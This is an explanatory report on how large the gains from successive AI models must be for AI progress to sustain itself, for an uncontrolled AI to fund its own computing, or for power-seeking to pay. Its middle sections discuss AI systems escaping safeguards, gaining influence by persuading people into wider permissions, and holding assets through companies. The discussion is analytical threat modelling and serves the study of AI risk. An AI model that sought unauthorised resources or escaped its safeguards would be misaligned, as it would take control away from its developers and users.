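# How large the economic gains from successive AI models must be to give AI systems power or let them escape safeguards

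## What counts as a gain, a model generation and leverage

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replace their large AI models every few months with newer ones that usually do more or cost less. AI safety researchers have long worried that such systems might one day gain power over people or escape the limits their developers set. Gaining power takes computers, which somebody has to pay for, and an AI system that does more valuable work brings in more money to pay for them. This raises the question of how much each new model would have to add, in output, revenue or efficiency, before AI systems could gain that power or escape those limits, and whether a series of small gains would keep them from doing so. Nobody appears to have published a single figure that answers this, partly because "gain" and "power" each cover several different things.

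Suppose a clerk at an insurance company settles 50 claims a day using an AI model. With the developer's next model she settles 60, which makes her 20 percent more productive. The insurer can handle more claims with the same staff, or the same number with fewer people, and the developer may be able to charge the insurer more. The model itself receives nothing, because it has no bank account and the extra settlements belong to the insurer.

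The model's position may change. An insurer that has come to rely on those ten claims has a reason to let the model read more files, approve small claims without a signature, and keep running when something looks odd. This gives the model a kind of influence, though the 20 percent figure doesn't measure how much.

### Four quantities called "gain"

The clerk's ten extra claims are an economic gain, meaning the extra output, revenue or cost saving that a new model makes possible compared with the model before it. Researchers and companies also use "gain" in a different sense, for a higher capability score, which they measure with standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model, according to the *Overview* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A model scores higher if it does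 well on the harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

The practical value of a point on this scale varies. In a worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 145 to 150 lifts a model's expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 48 to 72 percent, but lifts its expected score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, only from 49 to 59 percent. The forum post *General capability* likens the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. For the clerk, five points may be worth nothing if the old model already read claim forms well enough.

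*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to hundreds of models. Programmers there use models close to the best available, while much weaker models dominate role-play and translation. For many uses, the best models' extra intelligence did not seem to justify their higher price.

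A gain can also mean the same capability for less money. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of models that were the best available in 2023 fell roughly a thousandfold. Yet the average price buyers paid per token (the short piece of text that sellers bill by) stayed about constant, which is consistent with buyers moving to better models as the old ones got cheaper.

Whether a price cut raises a seller's revenue depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of tokens sold with respect to price is −1.1, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 1.1 percent and revenue by about 0.1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one in size, which implies that cheaper tokens do little for sellers' revenue in the short run. They call the estimate preliminary,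 and it rests on day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model. Some of the response is presumably buyers switching hosts. The estimate is weak evidence of how much total AI use would grow after years of falling prices.

Developers also pay to train the model. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training computation to reach the same level of capability. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that doubles both its chips and its algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute.

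The multiplication is a simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in training methods have mostly helped very large training runs. If that holds, better software on an unchanged stock of chips delivers a smaller gain than the multiplication implies.

People often confuse the remaining two kinds of gain, productivity and revenue. If the insurer pays a fixed subscription per clerk, the increase from 50 claims to 60 doesn't change the developer's revenue. Revenue can also grow because more insurers subscribe, even if no clerk works faster.

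An AI company's revenue can grow quickly while most firms report no effect from AI. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects company announcements in which Anthropic's revenue run rate (its current pace of sales, scaled up to a year) rose from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A minority of firms may do most of the buying, and a clerk can work faster for a good while before the gain shows up in the whole company's accounts. The survey also covers years in which models were much weaker than those of 2026.

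Some of the value of AI models goes to their users rather than their sellers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online choice experiments to measure how much money people would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. They estimate that the benefit to consumers substantially exceeds the firms' revenue. Similarly, Peterson argues that business customers that own factories or distribution networks may take the profit from a highly productive model and leave little for its developer.

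### Gains per generation

A model generation is a new frontier model, among the most capable of its day, that replaces the previous one. The time between generations varies a lot, and so does the improvement in capability. On OpenRouter, the most-used model typically held that position for only a few months, and Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

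A developer can therefore make its gain per model look as small as it likes by releasing more often, so a figure per generation means little without the time between generations. If every generation made the clerk 20 percent more productive, two generations a year would raise her output by 44 percent over the year, and four would slightly more than double it.

### Who holds the leverage

Leverage is the ability to use money, computation, position or skill to change outcomes against the wishes of others. A new model might increase the leverage of the developer, the user or the AI system itself.

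The developer's leverage comes from its revenue, its computers and its control over who may use the model and on what terms. Revenue overstates its financial leverage, since most of the money may already be spent. Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to figures Peterson reports. Investors will cover such losses as long as they expect later models to earn the money back, which gives them influence over the developer too.

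The user's leverage is easier to see. The insurer can undercut its rivals or employ fewer clerks, and the clerk may have less bargaining power even though her own productivity rose.

The extreme case is what writers on AI risk call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others combined. The holder could be a company, a state or an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues worry about a version of this in which Anthropic or the US government has capabilities vastly superior to everyone else's. They argue that rapid progress could turn a modest technical lead into a large gap in power.

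An AI system does not legally own the money earned with it. According to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), current law treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets. Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person, human beings and entities such as companies, and an AI system is neither.

Four American states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI in advance, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The Tennessee bill, introduced in February 2025 and law since April 2026, provides that a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine (FastDemocracy, 2025). A Missouri bill that was in committee in February 2026 would prevent AI systems from holding title to property and would treat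 any assets associated with them as belonging to people or organisations (LegiList, *SB 1474*, 2026).

So an economic gain gives an AI system power of its own only if something else happens too, such as a change in the law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds little doubt that a state could grant AI systems some kind of legal personality, and expects that other states would then probably recognise it, so one permissive country might be enough. Some scholars want this to improve safety. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a pilot in which the organisers gave money to a charity of the "choosing" of Claude, Anthropic's model. People held the money throughout, but the paper suggests that a system with assets in its own name would have a steadier incentive to behave well.

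Another route is through a company. AI Frontiers points out that the bans do not settle whether AI agents may run a corporation, which is a legal person. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one.) The Missouri bill would close this gap by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. Even without such a role, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns, the distinction between managing someone else's property and owning property can quickly disappear in practice. For example, if no one checks the payments that the insurer's model approves, the model determines where the insurer's money goes.

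The last route needs no legal standing. AI Frontiers concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI might gather wealth without it, just as a thief can spend money he does not own. Bans on AI personhood would do little to prevent this, which is one reason to treat the legal position as no more than an obstacle.

Power-seeking is an AI system's pursuit of resources or influence that its developers and users did not authorise. A system escapes its safeguards when it acts outside the limits set for it, even briefly. Either can happen without the other. A claims model that opens a file it was told to leave alone has briefly escaped its safeguards, but may have gained nothing by it. A model that persuades someone to give it wider permissions, while keeping to every technical limit, is seeking power but has not escaped its safeguards. Neither act requires a particular level of productivity, although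 a more capable system will presumably find more ways to do both.

### Three thresholds

"How large a gain" therefore has at least three answers, depending on what the gain is supposed to bring about.

- **Self-sustaining progress:** the gain at which better models speed up AI research so much that a self-sustaining acceleration begins, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human researchers and physical computation stop growing.
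- **Self-funding:** the gain at which an AI system outside human control could earn enough to pay for its own computing.
- **Power-seeking that pays:** the gain at which an AI system with aims of its own could expect more from taking resources or influence without permission than from cooperating.

These need not arrive together or in this order. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving AI training methods while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Progress could then sustain itself even if the clerk settled no more claims than before and no AI system controlled any money.

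Self-funding requires much less in one respect, since the AI only has to earn more than its server costs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI built to find money and pay those costs itself, which would let it run indefinitely with no identifiable owner. A modest model might earn that much in a decade when AI research as a whole was slowing down, provided that someone would still buy what it sold for more than its costs.

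An AI system has reason to seek power if it expects to do better that way than by behaving, given what it could gain, its chance of success and what it would lose if it failed. A more productive model may be more likely to succeed. It may also have more to lose, if its developers and users reward good work with more freedom or with money spent as it prefers. A larger economic gain could therefore move the system towards the threshold for seeking power or away from it.

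## How much software and hardware have improved per generation

All three thresholds depend on how fast models get better or cheaper. Researchers mostly express this as a yearly rate, with separate figures for software, chips and prices. The software rate is the hardest to estimate, and Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published figures differ by an order of magnitude.

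### Estimating software progress

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. A newer model usually performs better than an older one, but its developer has usually also used more computation to train it. So researchers estimate how much the extra computation alone should have improved the model, and attribute the remaining improvement to better algorithms. That remainder generally includes the effect of better training data too, since most methods can't separate the two.

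Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured quality by loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They began with a known formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, and the other letters are constants. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the data. In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, which Cunningham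 and colleagues round to 3x. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3x down to 1.8x a year.

One weakness is that developers adopted better algorithms and bigger computers at the same time, so the fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. The estimated rate also implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but the data include no direct example of a gain even half that large.

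Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at tasks instead of text. They used the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Some developers release a family of models in several sizes, all trained with the same algorithms, so differences within a family show the effect of computation alone. If time horizons depend only on effective compute, any growth in them that training computation doesn't explain must come from software. The resulting estimate is that software improved by about 3.5x a year. It is very uncertain, with bounds of roughly 2x to 37x reported by Tadepalli, and the evidence on families comes from only two, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

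A third approach uses many benchmarks at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assume that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models. According to Tadepalli, the results imply that software added 0.30 units of capability a year and computation added 0.27. If training computation grew about 4.5x a year over the period, the software gains were equivalent to increasing it by a little over 5x a year.

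The highest figure in this group is Ho's 2026 estimate of 10x a year for the whole of training, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran experiments on old and new designs instead of fitting a curve to published models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7x, or 3x rounded (1.8x to 6.3x) | Curve fitted to text prediction, 2012–2023 |
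| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x (about 2x to 37x) | Time horizon compared with training computation |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.3x to 1.5x | Experiments on individual methods |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier training runs | 2.1x to 2.5x | The same experiments, extrapolated |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | A little over 5x | Many benchmarks on one scale |
| Ho, 2026 | 10x | Whole of training |

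The two Gundlach rows are ranges because Cunningham and colleagues cite the higher figures, but the lower ones follow from the totals that Gundlach and colleagues report.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as software. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as the training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models cost much more to run. A one-off tenfold jump multiplies the annual rate of improvement by about 3.2 if the rate is measured over two years, but by only about 1.2 if it is measured over eleven.

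The data are also getting worse. Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of training computation since 2024 are uncertain. If a researcher underestimates the computation used to train a recent model, its algorithms will look better than they are.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of software improvement, giving half the weight to one based on the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. So 3x seems a reasonable working figure for software, though 2x or 10x would not be very surprising.

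### Software gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000x gain. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7x improvement over an older design, while the combined improvement was 7.9x.

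They then compared designs across a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one piece at a time. Its successor, the transformer, came out in 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run.

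For training runs of 2023's size, the switch to transformers and their early training recipe accounts for an extrapolated gain of 352x. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360x. For small training runs, the total is closer to 20x over a decade, less than the 32x expected over the same period from Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years.

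The frontier figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate analysis that supports the lower total, suggesting that the 22,000x figure may be too high by about a factor of ten.

The yearly rate of software progress depends on the baseline, and it can look rapid for years even if a developer discovers nothing. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers of one modern type and changes nothing else. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

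On these results, most of the past software gain would not have happened if computation had stopped growing, because developers got it by applying a few methods at larger and larger scale. The part of the gain that does not depend on scale is only about 9 percent a year. If computation stopped growing, new methods might also become harder to find, since some of the best ones look unimpressive in small experiments.

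Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments and that ideas get harder to find over time. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental computation in the long run, so if growth in computation halves, growth in time horizons halves too. If computation stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, they estimate that models will complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

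However, they assume that additional research labour, human or artificial, makes no difference, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stop at methods from 2023 and don't cover reasoning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). All of this evidence also comes from years when computation was growing fast. Even so, the evidence makes it doubtful that software would keep improving at 3x a year on a fixed stock of chips, unless AI systems themselves changed how research works.

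### Better chips and more chips

Computation grows because chips improve and because companies buy more of them, and published growth figures often combine the two. Tadepalli reports an estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues that computation per dollar grows about 1.3x a year as chips improve, slightly below the 1.4x of Moore's law.

The world's total stock of AI chips is growing much faster, by about 3.3x a year (doubling every seven months), according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If that figure refers to computing capacity, and a dollar buys 1.3x as much capacity each year, then spending must be growing about 2.5x a year. By this rough division, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth (in logarithmic terms) and better chips for the rest.

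The difference between better chips and more chips matters for the thresholds. Better chips cut the cost of computing for everyone who buys or rents it, including an AI system trying to pay for its own server. Extra chips belong to whoever bought them, so an AI system outside human control would benefit from a developer's new data centre only if it could break in or rent space there.

Performance per watt is a separate constraint. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner can increase computation only by installing chips that do more work per watt, however much money is available. Chips' performance per dollar may then be a poor predictor of how fast computation can grow.

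The computation used to train the largest models has grown faster than the stock of chips. It has increased 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is possible because a training run uses only part of a developer's chips. According to another estimate they cite, final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. A developer can raise that share for some years, but not past 100 percent.

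If software improves 3x a year and training computation grows 4.5x a year, effective compute grows 13.5x a year, though some of the software improvement may result from the growth in training computation.

### The price of the same capability

Prices have fallen faster than any of these rates. A 2025 analysis by Cottier and colleagues, which Tadepalli discusses, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part of the fall by studying open-weight models, which any company can download and host. They attribute about 1.3x a year to hardware and about 3x to algorithms. On graduate-level science questions, they estimate the algorithmic part at 3.2x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

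Hardware and algorithms together therefore explain a fall in price of about 4x a year. The rest reflects sellers' pricing decisions and developers' ability to spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. They can do this by training a small model on a large model's answers, or on far more text than usual. Tadepalli cites a rule of thumb that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts the cost of each run roughly tenfold. The developer's higher spending on training therefore offsets part of the fall in price.

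These price falls all measure catch-up, meaning how quickly a capability that once needed the best model becomes cheap. They don't show how quickly the best model improves. Catch-up probably matters more for self-funding than for power-seeking, because a cheap model that only matches last year's best may be of little use to an AI system trying to overpower defenders who have the newest models.

The price per token can also mislead, because buyers want completed tasks. The cost of a completed task is the price per token times the number of tokens used per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a model costs the insurer $1 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per claim and settles half of the claims correctly. Each correctly settled claim then costs 2 cents. A new reasoning model at the same token price uses 40,000 tokens per claim and settles 90 percent correctly,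 so each correctly settled claim costs about 4.4 cents, more than twice as much.

The insurer may still be much better off with the new model. If a clerk redoes each failed claim for $5, the average cost of a claim falls from about $2.51 to $0.54. This may be one reason buyers kept paying about the same per token, as Demirer and colleagues found, while old models got cheaper.

### From yearly rates to gains per generation

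The gain per generation is the yearly gain raised to the power of *m*/12, where *m* is the number of months between generations. A gain of 3x a year is 1.7x per generation if a new model arrives every six months, and 1.2x if one arrives every two months.

| Measure | Per year | Every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.09x | 1.04x |
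| Algorithmic efficiency, working figure | 3x | 1.73x | 1.44x | 1.20x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, high estimate | 10x | 3.16x | 2.15x | 1.47x |
| Total stock of AI chips | 3.3x | 1.82x | 1.49x | 1.22x |
| Training computation | 4.5x | 2.12x | 1.65x | 1.28x |
| Time horizon | 6.9x | 2.6x | 1.9x | 1.4x |

The last row uses METR's finding, which Tadepalli cites, that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

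Ho, Denain and colleagues find that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This equals 13 to 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, depending on which of two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130. Dividing the yearly gain by the number of releases a year gives the gain per generation. At 14 or 15 points a year, each new model would score about 7 points higher than its predecessor if releases came every six months, and a little over 2 points higher if they came every two months.

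Actual releases have come at the faster end of this range. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a new version in October and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The scores Ho, Denain and colleagues report for these models imply gains of roughly 4 points and then 7, each over four months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, less than a year after GPT-5, and released at least GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in between, so a new model came out every four months or less on average.

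The steps are even smaller across all developers' releases. In late 2025 the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. A new model could therefore take the lead by a narrow margin even while the whole group was improving quickly.

Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by one point, which is about 25 days of progress at the trend of 14 or 15 points a year. Progress would have slowed sharply if Anthropic had taken six months to gain that point, while a developer that gained a point every three weeks would be ahead of the trend.

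## How large a gain would let AI progress sustain itself

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If the models help enough, each improvement takes less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a model one ECI point better than its predecessor would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computation. They put the recent gain per point at 9 percent at most, though both numbers are very uncertain.

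### How a better model speeds up the next one

Suppose first that only people do the research. They tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. For algorithmic efficiency to keep growing at a steady percentage rate without more research effort, each 1 percent increase in efficiency has to make the yearly improvement 1 percent larger. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the corresponding change in yearly improvement is well below 1 percent, and steady growth has taken ever more research effort.

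AI adds a second route. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, and the model then helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the two routes together give a response above 1:

*a* + *b* × *c* × *d* > 1

All four letters are elasticities. *a* is the response of new improvements to the efficiency already reached, and *b* is their response to research effort. *c* is the response of research effort to the model's capability, and *d* is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the computation for experiments. As long as *a* is below 1, the condition can also take this form:

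[*b* / (1 − *a*)] × *c* × *d* > 1

The term in brackets is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 percent. This return is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use 3x a year for efficiency and the same for effort, since staff and chips at the leading developers have roughly tripled each year. This gives a return of 1. For *d* they use 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They get this figure by comparing models trained with different amounts of computation and assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computation does.

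With these numbers, a developer that doubles its algorithmic efficiency gets a model 4.5 points better. Because ideas have become harder to find, doubling efficiency again in the same time takes twice the research effort. To keep up that pace, the 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15 percent per point. The next doubling comes sooner if each point adds more than that and takes longer if it adds less.

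For a given threshold per point, the gain needed from each model depends on how often the developer releases one. At the recent trend of 14 or 15 points a year, a developer that releases a model every four months would need each one to roughly double its research effort. With a release every two months, each model would need to increase that effort by about 45 percent. The smaller gain per model would not make an acceleration any less likely, because the developer would release twice as many models.

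### Why full automation may not be enough

Even if AI systems do all the research, progress can slow down because ideas get harder to find or something else runs short. Cunningham and colleagues therefore disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, a burst in which years of progress take months or less.

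Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. The first system writes one paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the last.

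Forethought calls the return to research *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, doubling the software also doubles the research workforce, so the condition is met when *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of exactly 1, at which a fully automated developer would progress at a steady rate.

Progress below the threshold could still be very fast. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold within a year on the same chips, and progress would then keep slowing. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

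Researchers have estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate it at 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data, and give 90 percent intervals of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

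Most central estimates are above 1, which implies acceleration, but many of the intervals include values below 1. The data also describe human researchers, whose numbers grew over years. A sudden increase in AI researchers might produce more duplicated work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so the answer for today also depends on how much each better model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this. Their 9 percent comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, which the company published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies had not clearly shown any benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

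They call the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate" but don't explain why in detail. One problem is that the engineers estimated their own gains. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks, and found that AI made them less productive. Those tools were older, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on impressions. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4x to 2x.

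Engineers' work is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and most of the rest presumably went on computation. Their rule of thumb is that an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to it. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would then multiply total research effort by only about 1.6.

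The table repeats the calculation for the lower survey figures and for this correction. Only the 9 percent is an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, and the rest is calculated from the figures above.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Gain per point if people's work is a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9% | 3% |
| 2x | 4% | 1.5% |
| 1.4x | 2% | 0.7% |

To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to grow about elevenfold.

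Another way to check is to look at spending. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more computation for running AI researchers. Companies don't publish how much of their research budget goes to that computation. It would have to be at least half of the budget for an extra point to raise total research effort by 15 percent.

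Other measures show larger increases but are harder to translate into research effort. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

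AI systems are also still uneven researchers. They generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. METR tested how far spending more on AI agents can make up for this by having them speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

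### How easily the verdict changes

The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues give only the middle row of the next table. The other two rows repeat their calculation with a low and a high published estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, with research effort still growing 3x a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
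|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the threshold falls below the 9 percent estimate, and AI progress would already be sustaining itself if the fourfold productivity gain is also real. With a twofold gain, research effort rises about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold in every row.

The 10x figure also fits badly with the other numbers. If software improved 10x a year, training computation grew 4.5x, and *d* were 6.5, the best ECI score should rise by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by 13 to 16. Lowering *d* enough to match the actual rise puts the threshold back at about 12 percent. With software improving 3x a year, the predicted rise is 17 points, which is much closer to the actual rise.

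The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If developers' research effort is now growing faster than 3x a year and algorithms are not improving faster in response, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

The 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing, which is a more serious reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 9 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be at the threshold. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are probably getting close.

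Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. AI systems may be good at improving one part of the training process but poor at improving another, which soon limits overall progress. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's computing capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### More tasks and cheaper work

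Measuring research effort with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, its output per unit of computation on those tasks.

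A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to get cheaper to run and to take on new tasks, both fast enough. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of progress. If it only takes on more tasks, the developer has to spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more work.

For each, Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Using continuous yearly rates of 0.92 (about 2.5x a year) and 0.86 (about 2.4x a year), he gets 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

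The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. METR's task times suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. He counts only the 46 percent of horizon growth that he attributes to software, and adjusts for how much extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. He gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

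This seemingly comfortable margin rests on little data. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take more than four hours, and the estimate of how quickly longer horizons automate the remaining work depends on those 15. Recalculating the return with Tadepalli's method, but starting from tasks longer than one hour and leaving his other inputs unchanged, lowers it to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this is not a 49 percent probability of an acceleration, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of them. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the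 fastest fifth.

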